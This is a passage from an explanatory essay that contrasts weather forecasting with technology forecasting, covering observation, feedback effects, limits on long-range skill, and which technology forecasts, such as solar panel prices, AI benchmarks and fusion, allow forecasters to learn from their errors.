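Meteorologists also know the physical laws governing the atmosphere, and satellites and weather stations measure its current state. They can run many simulations from slightly different starting points and use the spread of results to estimate probabilities. Technology forecasters have no equations for what researchers will discover, and a company may hide how close it is to a new product. Good observations matter even when the science is well understood. Our World in Data reports that one-day forecasts in some poor countries can be worse than seven-day forecasts in rich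 ones, partly because poor countries have fewer instruments.

A third advantage of weather forecasting is that a forecast doesn't change the weather. Companies and governments respond to technology forecasts, as the semiconductor roadmap showed, so these forecasts can help cause or prevent the events they predict.

Even with these advantages, better short-range weather forecasts have not made long-range ones reliable. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for accurate prediction at one to two weeks for severe weather and about a month for large weather patterns. In 2025, ECMWF still described its seasonal forecasts as only modestly skilful. Technology forecasts may have different limits, because long trends in cost can be easier to predict than next year's price. But the weather record is a reason not to assume that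 skill over a few months will extend to decades.

Some technology forecasts come closer to these conditions than others. Researchers can collect solar panel prices every year, compare forecasts with a simple trend and test the same method on old data. AI benchmarks also give quick results, but developers replace them when systems reach the top score, which breaks the series. A forecast of the first commercial fusion plant has almost none of these advantages, because the event can happen only once and a forecaster may wait decades to learn from a mistake.
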